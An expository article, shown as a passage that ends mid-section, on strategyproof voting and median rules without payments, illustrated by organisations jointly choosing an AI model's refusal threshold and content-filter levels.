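# Strategyproof rules for choosing AI policies without payments

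## The problem: honest reports without payments

A strategyproof rule is a procedure for making a group decision in which no participant can get a better result by misstating what it wants. Researchers study such rules in social choice theory, which grew out of the analysis of voting, and in mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for procedures that lead self-interested participants to a desired outcome. Much of mechanism design relies on payments to or from participants to give them a reason to be honest. A smaller body of work covers decisions in which participants may not pay each other or be paid. Such a decision can arise when several organisations share an AI model and must agree on how it behaves, and each knows that its report will affect the result.

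### Five organisations and one threshold

Suppose five organisations share a model that estimates, for every request, the probability that answering will contribute to harm. The model refuses whenever the estimate exceeds a threshold, which the organisations must choose together. A lower threshold makes the model more cautious. Their ideal thresholds are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and each organisation likes a threshold less the further it is from its own ideal.

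An organisation can gain by misreporting its ideal if the policy is the mean of the reports, even though averaging looks fair. With honest reports the mean is 2.3 / 5 = 0.46, which is slightly lower than the organisation at 0.5 would like. The other four reports add up to 1.8, so if it reports 0.7 instead, the total rises to 2.5 and the mean to exactly 0.5. The size of the misreport is easy to work out because changing one of five reports moves the mean by a fifth of the change. An organisation that finds the mean 0.04 too low therefore overstates its ideal by 0.2.

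The others can make the same calculation. The organisation at 0.4 now faces a threshold of 0.5, and by reporting 0 it can lower the mean to 0.42. If reports must lie between 0 and 1, there is a stable outcome in which the organisations at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 report 0 and those at 0.5 and 0.9 report 1. The mean is then 0.4, and no organisation gains by changing its report. These reports show which way each organisation was trying to move the mean, but almost nothing about where its ideal lies.

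In *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, Conitzer and Walsh list that loss of information among several harms of strategic reporting. Participants who know less about the others also report less effectively, everyone spends effort working out how to misreport, and a widely liked option can lose merely because people expect it to. They acknowledge that some political theorists think supporters of democracy need not worry about any of this. For a refusal threshold, the worry still seems reasonable, since the organisations may later want to know what each of them actually considered safe.

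### Terms

A *stakeholder* is a person or organisation whose preferences over the model's behaviour should count. A *policy* is a complete specification of that behaviour. In the example it is a single number, but it could also specify how the model acts in every situation. A *rule* is a function from everyone's reports to a policy or a lottery over policies. The literature usually calls it a mechanism or, when the reports are rankings, a voting rule or social choice function.

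A rule is *strategyproof* if no stakeholder can ever get a result it prefers by misreporting, whatever the others report. Write f for the rule, rᵢ for the true preferences of stakeholder i, r′ᵢ for any other report it might make, r₋ᵢ for the reports of everyone else, and uᵢ for the utility that i derives from a policy, given its true preferences. The condition is then

uᵢ(f(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ)) ≥ uᵢ(f(r′ᵢ, r₋ᵢ)) for every i, rᵢ, r′ᵢ and r₋ᵢ.

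Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, calls the same inequality dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. He also gives a weaker, Bayesian version, in which honesty only has to be best on average over a probability distribution of the other participants' private information. Under the stronger version, stakeholders do not have to guess, so the organisation at 0.5 would not need to know or estimate the other four ideals to see that it should report 0.5.

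A rule that asks stakeholders for their preferences directly can match any more elaborate procedure, such as several rounds of bargaining, that gives each stakeholder a strategy that is best whatever the others do. The rule takes in each stakeholder's preferences and plays that strategy on the stakeholder's behalf. Lying to the rule would amount to playing some other strategy, which by assumption is no better. Nisan proves this result, the revelation principle, in a few lines in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*. Conitzer and Walsh report a limit to the broader principle, which also covers weaker kinds of equilibrium. This principle assumes that participants have unlimited computing power. In some cases where participants cannot work out their best lie, a procedure that invites lies does strictly better than any honest one.

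Two further properties concern the quality of the result. A rule is *unanimous* if it picks any policy that is every stakeholder's favourite. A policy is *Pareto efficient* if no other available policy is better for someone and worse for nobody. In the example, every threshold from 0.2 to 0.9 is Pareto efficient, but 0.95 is not, because all five organisations would rather have 0.9. The mean of honest reports satisfies both properties because it always lies between the lowest and highest ideals, so the mean rule's only defect so far is that it rewards lying.

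*Social welfare* is the sum of the stakeholders' utilities, weighted if some stakeholders count for more. It requires utilities that can be compared and added, and the best policy depends on how utility falls with distance. If each organisation loses utility in proportion to its distance from the threshold, the best threshold in the example is 0.4, where the distances add up to 0.9, compared with 0.96 at the mean. If each loses utility in proportion to the square of the distance, the mean is best.

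### What payments do

With squared losses, payments would remove the incentive to misreport under the mean. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which economists developed between 1961 and 1973, picks the policy with the highest social welfare and charges each participant for the effect of its report on the others, in Nisan's words the "total damage that he causes". Suppose each organisation's loss is worth one million dollars times the squared distance. Without the organisation at 0.5, the other four would settle on their own mean, 0.45. Its honest report moves the threshold to 0.46, which costs the four $400 in total. It pays that $400 and bears its own loss of $1,600, for a total of $2,000. If it reports 0.7 instead, it gets its ideal threshold but pays $10,000 for the damage to the others. A participant's own loss plus its charge equals the whole group's loss minus an amount its report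 cannot affect, so it does best by letting the rule minimise the group's true loss. Without payments, this alignment disappears, and so does the common scale for comparing one organisation's loss with another's. A stakeholder can then claim any intensity of preference without being charged. Nisan's illustration is an auction that gives the item free to whoever claims to value it most, so every bidder would name an enormous figure.

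Groups often can't use payments. Schummer and Vohra (2011), in *Mechanism Design without Money*, attribute this constraint to ethics and institutions, and give the examples of political decisions and organ donation, where the law forbids monetary compensation. Payments would raise a similar problem for a shared model, because an organisation with a large budget could place a higher dollar value on the same shift in the threshold and so pull the result further towards its ideal.

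A designer who cannot charge for influence may still be able to keep reports honest by accepting less welfare. The *approximation ratio*, which some authors call distortion, is the factor by which a rule's welfare or cost can fall short of the best possible in the worst case. For example, suppose that everybody reports honestly, the rule picks the mean, and cost is the total distance. On the five ideals above, the mean gives a total of 0.96 and the best possible is 0.9, a ratio of about 1.07. The ratio is larger with four organisations at 0 and one at 1, because the mean is then 0.2 and the distances add up to 1.6, while a threshold of 0 would give a total of 1. No arrangement of five ideals produces a larger ratio, so the approximation ratio of the mean for five stakeholders is 1.6. Computer scientists ordinarily approximate because an exact optimum takes too long to compute. Procaccia and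 Tennenholtz were the first to propose approximation as a way of obtaining strategyproofness without payments, according to Zhou and Cheng (2015), in *A Survey on Approximation Mechanism Design without Money for Facility Games*.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Plurality voting, like the mean, can be manipulated. Suppose that three organisations choose among three policies for a class of borderline requests: refuse, answer with a warning (*warn*), or answer plainly (*answer*). Each names one policy as its favourite, the policy with the most votes wins, and ties go to the more cautious policy. One organisation votes for refuse and another for warn. The third prefers answer to warn and warn to refuse. If it votes honestly, the three policies tie and refuse wins, which is its worst result. It does better by voting for warn, which then wins by two votes to one. This example is a version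 of one in Conitzer and Walsh.

In the early 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently showed that the failure is general, in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard 1973) and *Strategy-proofness and Arrow's conditions* (Satterthwaite 1975). Here is Nisan's version of their theorem, in the terms used above.

> Let A be a finite set of at least three policies, and let f be a rule that selects exactly one policy in A for every combination of the stakeholders' strict rankings of A. If f is strategyproof and selects every policy in A for at least one combination, then f is dictatorial, meaning that it always selects the favourite policy of one fixed stakeholder.

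Each condition matters, and dropping one often lets in a reasonable rule.

- **At least three possible results.** Between two policies, majority voting is strategyproof, because a vote for the policy one likes less can only help that policy. The theorem therefore requires that all the policies in A can actually win. Otherwise a designer could list a hundred policies, ignore ninety-eight of them and hold a majority vote on the rest.
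- **Every strict ranking is allowed.** A stakeholder may hold any order of preference, however odd. For thresholds this would include an organisation that likes 0.2 and 0.9 and detests everything between.
- **Exactly one policy, without chance.** The reports determine the result completely. The rule may neither leave a tie standing nor toss a coin.
- **A finite set.** Moreno and Walker observe that the original theorem, with its finite set and unrestricted preferences, left open whether a natural structure on the options, such as their order along a line, would permit something better.

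Many textbooks require unanimity where Nisan requires that every policy can win. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) shows that a strategyproof rule under which every policy can win is also unanimous, so the difference is slight. A more elaborate procedure doesn't help either. Gibbard derived the voting result from a broader one about games in general: only a trivial game can guarantee each player a strategy that is best against everything the others might do, whatever the players want.

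The theorem guarantees that a profitable lie exists for some combination of rankings, but it doesn't establish how common such combinations are. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) shows that, with three options, a random misreport by a single random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability if the rule is far from being a dictatorship and far from having only two possible results.

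### Why it holds for three policies

Two stakeholders, say a hospital and a university, and three policies are enough to show the idea of the proof. The policies are refuse, warn and answer. The argument is a version of Sen's proof, as presented in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* (Demuynck, 2026), shortened for three policies. It shows that if a rule is strategyproof and unanimous, one of the two stakeholders must be a dictator.

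The rule never selects a policy if both stakeholders rank some other policy above it. To see why, suppose both rank answer above warn, but the rule selects warn. Now suppose the hospital moves answer to the top of its ranking. The result cannot change, because otherwise a hospital with one of these two rankings would gain by reporting the other. For the same reason, the result stays the same when the university also moves answer to the top. Both stakeholders now rank answer first, but the rule still selects warn, which contradicts unanimity.

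The next step shows that the rule cannot select a compromise. Suppose the hospital ranks "refuse" first, the university ranks "answer" first, and the rule selects "warn". By the preliminary fact, both must rank "warn" second. Each can then misreport by ranking "warn" last.

| Hospital's report | University's report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| refuse, warn, answer | answer, warn, refuse | warn (supposed) |
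| refuse, answer, warn | answer, warn, refuse | answer |
| refuse, warn, answer | answer, refuse, warn | refuse |
| refuse, answer, warn | answer, refuse, warn | both answer and refuse: impossible |

If only the hospital pushes warn down, both reports place answer above warn, so the rule cannot select warn. It cannot select refuse either, because the hospital would then have obtained its favourite by lying. It must therefore select answer. By the same reasoning, it must select refuse if only the university pushes warn down. If both push warn down, the university's report differs from the hospital-only case only in the order of its lower places. Answer is still the university's favourite, so a strategyproof rule must still select answer. But the same reasoning applied to the university-only case requires the rule to select refuse. It cannot select both, so it could not have selected warn for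 the original reports, and it always selects the favourite of one stakeholder or the other.

The last step is to show that the same stakeholder wins every time. Reordering second and third places cannot change the winner, because a stakeholder could then misreport that order to get its favourite. Suppose the hospital wins when it favours refuse and the university favours answer. The hospital must also win with refuse when the university favours warn. If it did not, a university with the ranking answer, warn, refuse would name warn as its favourite and get warn instead of refuse. The hospital must also win when it favours warn and the university favours answer. If it did not, a hospital with the ranking warn, refuse, answer would name refuse and get refuse instead of answer. Each step replaces one stakeholder's favourite with the third policy, and repeating these steps covers all six pairs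 of differing favourites. The hospital wins in all of them, so it is a dictator. With only two policies, there is no third one to substitute, so this argument does not apply and majority voting is still strategyproof.

Demuynck extends the result to larger groups by induction. He merges two stakeholders into one whose report counts twice, then applies the theorem to the smaller group to find a dictator. He shows that if this dictator is one of the unmerged stakeholders, that stakeholder is also a dictator of the full group. If it is the merged stakeholder, one of the original two is a dictator of the full group.

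### Three ways round

A designer who wants to choose among more than two policies without a dictator has to give up one of the theorem's other conditions.

One option is to restrict the preferences. If every organisation has a single favourite threshold and likes others less the further they lie from it on either side, choosing the median of the reports, here 0.4, is strategyproof. But the stakeholders' actual preferences must fit the restriction. Conitzer and Walsh warn that a designer who declares all other rankings invalid merely forces some participants to misreport.

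A rule can use the reports to choose a lottery over policies. This helps less than one might expect when preferences are unrestricted. Gibbard proved in 1977 that every strategyproof rule of this kind is then a random mixture of rules that each depend on only one stakeholder's report or have at most two possible results.

Another option is to accept approximate honesty, where a stakeholder can gain from misreporting, but only up to a small, known amount. The mean is a crude example. When n stakeholders report numbers between 0 and 1, no single report can move the mean by more than 1/n, which is 0.2 for a group of five and 0.001 for a group of a thousand. A stakeholder in the larger group may not bother to lie for so little, but if all thousand lie in the same direction, they can still move the threshold a long way.

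## Median rules for a single setting

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem allows stakeholders to rank policies in any order. When the policy is a threshold, most of those orders are implausible. An organisation that considers 0.3 the right level of caution will presumably prefer 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.1. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) defines a stakeholder's preferences as single-peaked if the stakeholder has one favourite point p on the line, its peak, and prefers the nearer of any two points on the same side of p. In symbols, the stakeholder prefers x to y whenever y < x < p or p < x < y.

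The definition doesn't restrict how a stakeholder compares points on opposite sides of its peak. If two organisations both have a peak at 0.5, one that fears liability might prefer 0.3 to 0.6, while one whose staff complain about refusals might prefer 0.6. Neither has to put a number on its losses, though the definition covers losses proportional to distance from the peak or to the square of that distance.

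### Why honesty is best under a median

The median of an odd number of reports is the middle one when they are sorted. For the five organisations, whose ideals are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, it is 0.4. To see that the rule is strategyproof, take any organisation with peak p and let m be the median when it reports p honestly.

- **p = m.** The organisation already has its favourite threshold.
- **p < m.** The organisation wants a stricter threshold. Any other report at or below m leaves the median at m, because the middle report is still the same one. A report above m either leaves the median alone or raises it, which takes it further from p.
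- **p > m.** The organisation wants a looser threshold. Any other report at or above m changes nothing, and a report below m can only lower the median.

The organisation with an ideal of 0.5 gained by overstating it under the mean, but it cannot gain by misreporting under the median. When the others report 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the median is 0.4 if the organisation reports 0.4 or more, 0.35 if it reports 0.35, and 0.3 if it reports 0.1. It can therefore only bring about thresholds from 0.3 to 0.4, and an honest report gives it 0.4, the closest of these to its ideal. Under the mean, it could get any threshold from 0.36 to 0.56, but it would have to misreport its ideal to get 0.5.

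Groups of organisations can't gain by coordinating their reports either. Suppose a group raises the median above m. Fewer reports than before must then lie at or below m, so at least one member with a peak at or below m must have reported a value above m. That member is worse off because the threshold has moved further from its peak. Likewise, any group that lowers the median includes a member that loses. This argument assumes that members can't compensate one another. If the organisation at 0.9 paid the one at 0.4 to report 0.5, the threshold would rise to 0.5 and both might be content.

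The median also wins every head-to-head majority vote. The organisations at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 vote for 0.4 over any higher threshold, and those at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 vote for it over any lower one. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that this holds for any odd number of voters. With an even number there may be two middle reports, and Black let one voter break the tie.

Participants still have to understand that honesty is best. Bade and Gonczarowski (2016), in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, show that the median fails a stricter standard, obvious strategyproofness, which requires the worst possible result from honesty to be at least as good as the best possible result from a lie. If the organisation at 0.5 reports honestly, the threshold could be 0, since all the others might report 0. The threshold could be 0.5 if it reports 0.6 and all the others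 report 0.5. Someone who compares these two possibilities without holding the other reports fixed may think that lying could help.

Choosing the lowest report does meet the stricter standard if the group decides gradually. A chair could raise the threshold from 0 in small steps and stop at the first objection. An organisation whose ideal lies above the current step loses nothing by staying silent, because it prefers any later stopping point up to its ideal and can object when the threshold gets there. But the result is then always the most cautious ideal, 0.2 in the example. Bade and Gonczarowski prove that the only other unanimous rules of this kind give one participant a free choice within some central range and require others' consent outside it. Organisations with a policy team can probably follow the three cases above, so the median's failure to meet the stricter standard seems a weak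 reason to give it up.

### Moulin's theorem and phantoms

Other rules for a threshold besides the median are also strategyproof. Moulin (1980) identified the whole family in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*. A rule is *anonymous* if the result stays the same when stakeholders swap reports. Weymark's version of the theorem is as follows.

Suppose n stakeholders may have any single-peaked preferences over a set of policies on a line. A rule that selects one policy is strategyproof, anonymous and Pareto efficient if and only if it selects the median of the n reported peaks and n − 1 fixed numbers. Each fixed number is either a policy in the set or the set's lower or upper limit.

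The fixed numbers are called *phantoms* because they act like the ballots of extra voters who never change their minds. The n reports and n − 1 phantoms make 2n − 1 numbers, an odd total, so there are no ties to break. Because there are fewer phantoms than stakeholders, the middle number can't lie below all the real reports or above all of them, so the result is always Pareto efficient.

Without the requirement of Pareto efficiency, the family grows to medians with n + 1 phantoms, or six for five organisations, if the possible results form an unbroken range. If all six phantoms were at 0.3, the threshold would be 0.3 whatever anybody reported, which is strategyproof but useless. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) notes that, without anonymity, a full description takes 2ⁿ parameters, or 32 for five organisations. That larger family includes dictatorships and medians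 in which some reports count several times. Moulin considered only rules that ask for peaks and ignore the rest of each ranking. Weymark shows that the theorem above doesn't need this assumption, because every strategyproof and Pareto efficient rule on single-peaked preferences already depends only on the peaks.

Weymark's proof starts from a single stakeholder, with everyone else's report fixed. The results this stakeholder can bring about form an interval from some α to some β. A strategyproof rule must choose the point in that interval nearest to the stakeholder's peak, since otherwise the stakeholder would lie to get it. That point is the median of α, β and the peak. Weymark then adds stakeholders one at a time and shows that α and β depend on the other reports in the same way. One number for each subset of stakeholders therefore describes the entire rule. That number is the result when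 the members of the subset report the bottom of the scale and everyone else reports the top. Under anonymity, only the size of the subset matters, which leaves n + 1 numbers. Pareto efficiency settles two of these, because the rule must choose the bottom if everyone reports it, and the top if everyone reports that.

A designer can therefore choose the phantoms for five organisations by deciding what the threshold should be if one, two, three or four organisations wanted a threshold of 1 and the rest wanted 0. These four thresholds are the phantoms, and they should not decrease as more organisations want 1.

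| Phantoms | Threshold for the five ideals | Threshold if three report 0 and two report 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Two phantoms at each end cancel out, which leaves the plain median. If one moves from the top to the bottom, the rule selects the second-lowest report. The threshold can then be as loose as t only if at least four of the five organisations report t or more. In the example, four organisations accept 0.3 but only three accept 0.4. A group might want this rule if it considers a harmful answer harder to put right than an unnecessary refusal. With all four phantoms at the bottom, the rule selects the lowest report, so each organisation can veto loosening. A group that already has a threshold could put all four phantoms at that threshold. It would then change only if every organisation wanted to move it in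 the same direction, and it would move to the nearest report.

Evenly spaced phantoms make the rule *proportional*, meaning that whenever every report is 0 or 1, the threshold equals the share of organisations that reported 1. If three organisations report 0 and two report 1, the reports and phantoms in order are 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 1. The middle number is 0.4, which is the share that reported 1. The plain median would be 0. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) studies how to divide a budget between projects and shows that, with two projects, only evenly spaced phantoms are proportional. Dividing a budget between two projects has the same form as setting a threshold, because one number fixes the division. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) shows that when the group's membership may vary, this is the only rule that is both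 proportional and strategyproof, even without assuming anonymity or continuity.

From honest reports, the median with evenly spaced phantoms also selects the point that the mean rule would reach if organisations lied to influence it. In the stable outcome of the mean rule, every organisation with an ideal above that point reports 1 and every organisation with an ideal below it reports 0. The point therefore equals the share of organisations with ideals above it, unless it coincides with an organisation's ideal and that organisation's report makes up the difference. In the example, this point is 0.4. A group that likes the mean because it gives weight to minorities can therefore use this median to get the result the mean would produce in practice, and learn everyone's real ideal as well.

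The phantoms must stay fixed while the reports come in. Anyone who could set them after seeing the reports could choose among many thresholds, which would give the organisations a reason to distort their reports. Choosing the phantoms is also a decision about who gets their way, and no theorem about honest reporting determines which phantoms to choose.

### What the median costs

The median minimizes the total distance between the threshold and the ideals. Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems*, a survey of work on placing a public facility where participants live along a line. Any move away from the median takes the threshold further from more than half of the stakeholders by the full amount of the move, and closer to the rest by no more than that, so the total distance increases. For the five ideals, the total is smallest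 at 0.4.

This result holds for the plain median, and rules with other phantoms achieve only part of it. Selecting the second-lowest report gives a total distance of 1.0 in the example. If two organisations were at 0 and three at 1, it would select 0, for a total distance of 3, while a threshold of 1 would give 2. Evenly spaced phantoms do badly when one organisation differs from all the others. With four at 0 and one at 1, they and the mean both select 0.2, which makes the total distance 1.6 times the minimum.

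**Squared distance.** A group that gives large distances more than proportional weight may prefer to minimise the sum of squared distances, as the mean does. In the example, the sum is 0.31 at the median and 0.292 at the mean, so using the strategyproof median raises it by about 6 per cent. The increase is largest when a bare majority sits at one end and the rest at the other. With three organisations at 0 and two at 1, the sum is 2 at the median and 1.2 at the mean, a ratio of 1.67, which is the highest possible for five organisations. The worst-case ratio approaches 2 as the group grows. Feldman and Wilf (2011), in *Strategyproof Location on a Network and the mini-Sum-of-Squares Objective*, prove that it never exceeds 2 and that no strategyproof rule that avoids chance has a better worst case. Some papers compare the square roots of the sums instead, so the bound becomes √2, as *Approximately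 Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (2013) reports.

The median is tied for best in the worst case, but other strategyproof rules can do better on average. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* shows that evenly spaced phantoms give the highest expected welfare of any strategyproof rule when ideals are uniformly distributed and loss is squared distance. A designer who expects opinions to spread over the whole scale and worries about large distances from people's ideals therefore has a reason to use evenly spaced phantoms.

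**The worst-off member.** A group might instead want to minimise the largest distance between the threshold and any member's ideal. The best threshold is then halfway between the lowest and highest ideals. In the example this is 0.55, and nobody is more than 0.35 away. But the organisation at 0.2 can lower the midpoint to 0.45 by reporting 0. The median is strategyproof, but it is 0.5 away from the ideal of the organisation at 0.9, so its largest distance is about 1.43 times the smallest possible (0.5 / 0.35).

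Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013) show in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money* that 2 is the best worst-case ratio a strategyproof rule can achieve here without using chance. Any rule that always picks a threshold between the lowest and highest ideals achieves it, because the largest distance from the threshold to an ideal is then at most the whole range, and no threshold can make it less than half the range. All of Moulin's medians with n − 1 phantoms therefore have the same worst-case ratio, so a designer can't use it to choose between them.

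In lecture notes for a University of Toronto course, Shah gives a short proof that no strategyproof rule has a ratio below 2. Suppose one did, and two organisations report 0 and 1. Choosing either end would make the largest distance 1, twice the best possible, so the rule must choose some y strictly between 0 and 1. Now suppose the organisations' real ideals are 0 and y. By the same reasoning, the rule must choose a threshold strictly between 0 and y if both are honest. But if the organisation at y reports 1 instead, the reports are again 0 and 1, and the rule chooses y. The organisation gains by lying, so the rule isn't strategyproof. The argument also works for larger groups if all the additional organisations are at 0. Feldman and Wilf use the same idea for squared distance, with half of the group at each end.

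### Using a lottery on a line

Choosing by lottery improves both worst cases from 2 to 3/2. For the worst-off member, Procaccia and Tennenholtz propose the *left-right-middle* lottery, which selects the lowest and highest reports with probability 1/4 each and the midpoint between them with probability 1/2. If the organisation with the lowest ideal lowers its report by d, the midpoint moves d/2 towards the organisation's ideal. Because the midpoint is selected half the time, the organisation gains at most d/4 on average. But the lowest report moves d away from its ideal, so it also loses d/4 on average, and the gain never exceeds the loss. The same calculation applies to an organisation in the middle of the range that tries to extend the range.

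If the reports span a range of length L, the largest distance is L when the lottery picks either end and L/2 when it picks the midpoint. The expected largest distance is 3L/4, which is 3/2 times the best possible value of L/2. Procaccia and Tennenholtz prove that no strategyproof lottery has a better worst-case ratio.

For squared distance, Feldman and Wilf's rule selects the mean with probability 1/2 and otherwise selects the ideal of one stakeholder drawn at random. A stakeholder that misreports its ideal by d can move the mean towards its true ideal by at most d/n, for an expected gain of at most d/(2n). But with probability 1/(2n) the rule selects its false report, which is d away from its true ideal, so the expected loss is at least as large as the gain. The expected sum of squared distances is exactly 1.5 times the minimum for every set of ideals, and Feldman and Wilf prove that no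 strategyproof lottery has a better worst case.

They show that both lotteries are built the same way. Each starts with rules, such as the median or a dictatorship, under which a lie that changes the result moves it away from the liar's preferred result by the full amount of the change. The lottery gives half of the probability to those rules and half to the average of their results. Any gain a liar gets from moving the average is therefore offset by its loss under the rules themselves.

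The lotteries improve on the median only in bad cases. On the five ideals, both do worse than the median on the measures they were designed for. The lottery figures below are averages over the draw, and the mean and midpoint figures assume that everyone reports honestly, even though those rules are not strategyproof.

| Rule | Total distance | Sum of squares | Largest distance | Strategyproof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
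| Median (0.4) | 0.90 | 0.310 | 0.50 | yes |
| Second-lowest report (0.3) | 1.00 | 0.420 | 0.60 | yes |
| Mean (0.46) | 0.96 | 0.292 | 0.44 | no |
| Midpoint (0.55) | 1.15 | 0.333 | 0.35 | no |
| Left-right-middle lottery | 1.45 | 0.639 | 0.525 | on average |
| Mean or random stakeholder | 1.12 | 0.438 | 0.51 | on average |

The median is better than the left-right-middle lottery for the worst-off member whenever it falls in the middle half of the range, which here runs from 0.375 to 0.725. A lottery is more attractive when a group expects to split into two distant camps of nearly equal size.

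"On average" in the table also assumes that stakeholders care only about the expected distance. The lotteries are strategyproof under this assumption, whereas the median needs only single-peaked preferences. Suppose the organisation at 0.2 loses in proportion to the square of the distance. Under the left-right-middle lottery, its expected loss is 0.184 if it reports honestly and 0.164 if it reports 0. Squaring gives large distances more weight, so the organisation accepts a slightly worse result at the near end to pull the midpoint closer. A designer who doesn't know the shape of the stakeholders' losses can't rely on these lotteries for honest reports.

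### When some stakeholders care much more

All the ratios so far count each organisation's distance equally. Suppose instead that three organisations want a threshold of 0 and use the model only occasionally, so each loses 1 per unit of distance. Two others want a threshold of 1 and lose 100 each per unit, because they have built their main product on the model. The median is 0, which gives a combined loss of 200. A threshold of 1 would give a combined loss of 3, so the median's loss is about 67 times the smallest possible. Evenly spaced phantoms would give a threshold of 0.4 and a combined loss of 121.2, which is still about 40 times the smallest possible.

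The loss has no upper limit, since the weight of 100 could be any number. Asking the organisations how much they care doesn't help, because without payments they can exaggerate freely. A strategyproof rule that selects a single threshold therefore has to ignore such claims, so whatever it selects here, some weights make the choice arbitrarily bad. If it selects anything below 1, the two organisations might care enormously, and if it selects 1, the three might.

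The group can do better if the weights come from something the organisations can't misreport, such as audited numbers of users. Counting each of the two heavy reports a hundred times gives a weighted median of 1, and the three-case proof that the median is strategyproof still holds when a report counts more than once. But the rule is no longer anonymous, and the organisations would have to agree on the weights first. Moulin concluded that, with single-peaked preferences, "it makes little sense to object against the Condorcet procedure", by which he meant the median and its variants. That seems too strong for a case like this one, where two organisations could lose their main product to spare three others a minor inconvenience.

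### When preferences over refusals have no single peak

Preferences over a threshold need not be single-peaked, even though thresholds lie on a line. For example, a firm that tests its clients' computer systems for weaknesses might find a middle threshold worse than either a loose or a strict one. It likes a loose threshold best because the model then helps with the entire job. With a strict threshold, the model refuses anything that resembles an attack, so the firm uses other tools but at least knows that the model isn't helping criminals. With a middle threshold, the model would start a task and then refuse halfway through, while a patient attacker could still get harmful help by splitting a request into innocent-looking parts.

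Suppose this firm likes 0.9 best, then 0.2, and 0.5 least. The other four organisations report 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. If the firm honestly reports 0.9, the median is 0.5. If it reports 0.2, the median is 0.2, which it prefers. The case-by-case proof fails here because it assumes that moving the threshold away from a stakeholder's favourite always makes that stakeholder worse off.

Researchers have found strategyproof rules for some other shapes of preference, though they are often cruder. Preferences are *single-dipped* if a stakeholder has one worst point and prefers options further from it, as with the site of a waste plant. Chan and colleagues describe strategyproof rules for this case that use a majority vote to choose between two locations fixed in advance. *Anonymity and strategy-proofness on a domain of single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2024) considers groups whose members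 may have preferences of either shape. *Facility location with double-peaked preference* (2015) studies stakeholders with two favourite points, one on each side of their own location, and proves that no strategyproof lottery can guarantee the worst-off member a ratio below 3/2.

Before choosing a rule, a designer could test whether real organisations have single-peaked preferences over refusals by showing each one what the model does at several thresholds and asking for a full ranking, with an assurance that the answers won't affect the decision. If only one or two organisations rank a middle threshold below thresholds on both sides of it, the median may still be a reasonable choice. The others would still have no reason to lie, because the median's guarantee for each organisation depends only on that organisation's own preferences.

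### Rescaling the score, and thresholds in use

The scale on which a model measures risk is often arbitrary. Microsoft's Q&A page *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API* explains that OpenAI's moderation service scores each text from 0 to 1 for every category of harm. A higher score means greater confidence that the text breaks OpenAI's policy, but developers should not read the scores as probabilities. A score of 0.8 therefore needn't indicate twice the risk of 0.4.

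The median doesn't depend on such distances. Suppose an engineer replaces every score by its square. Requests keep their order of risk, and an organisation that wanted a threshold of 0.4 now wants 0.16. The five ideals become 0.04, 0.09, 0.16, 0.25 and 0.81. Their median is 0.16, so the model refuses the same requests as before. Preferences also remain single-peaked, because the definition refers only to the order of points. The mean of the new ideals is 0.27, which corresponds to 0.52 on the old scale instead of 0.46. Under the mean, an engineer could therefore change which requests the model refuses by changing the scale.

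Phantoms at the ends of the scale also cause no problem when the scores are rescaled, but phantoms in between have to move with the scores. If the group kept its phantoms at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 after the squaring, the median would be 0.25, or 0.5 on the old scale. A group that uses evenly spaced phantoms therefore has to decide on which scale they are evenly spaced. This reasoning about rescaling does not apply if a new version of the model changes the order of requests. The model then refuses a different set of requests at a threshold of 0.4, and the organisations have to report again.

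Several deployed systems have adjustable thresholds of this kind. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, in a version from late 2024, describes filters that run alongside OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. They rate the severity of content in four categories (violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm) as safe, low, medium or high. By default, the filters block content rated medium or high in both users' prompts and the model's answers. Customers can move the threshold for each category with a slider, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*. WSO2, which sells software for managing access to AI models, documents a finer scale for a related Microsoft service. Administrators set a number from 0 to 7 for each category, and the software blocks content rated at or above that number. One example in the documentation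 uses 3 for self-harm, 4 for hate and violence, and 5 for sexual content.

These instructions are written for one customer who chooses the levels alone. Several organisations that shared a deployment could choose them by a median, since Moulin's theorem also covers a short list of ordered options. If five organisations wanted the violence filter to start blocking at low, low, medium, medium and high, the median would be medium. They would not have to decide how far apart the levels are, as they would to take a mean. With four categories, though, they would have to choose four thresholds, and an organisation's view of one might depend on how the other thresholds are set.

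## Several settings at once

Organisations that share a model have to agree on more than one setting. Suppose a security firm, a publisher and a hospital must choose a refusal threshold, the usual length of answers and how direct they are. Each setting runs from 0, the model's present behaviour, to 1, the largest change under discussion. Each organisation reports an *ideal point*, which lists its favourite value for every setting. The *coordinate-wise median* gives each setting the median of the values reported for it.

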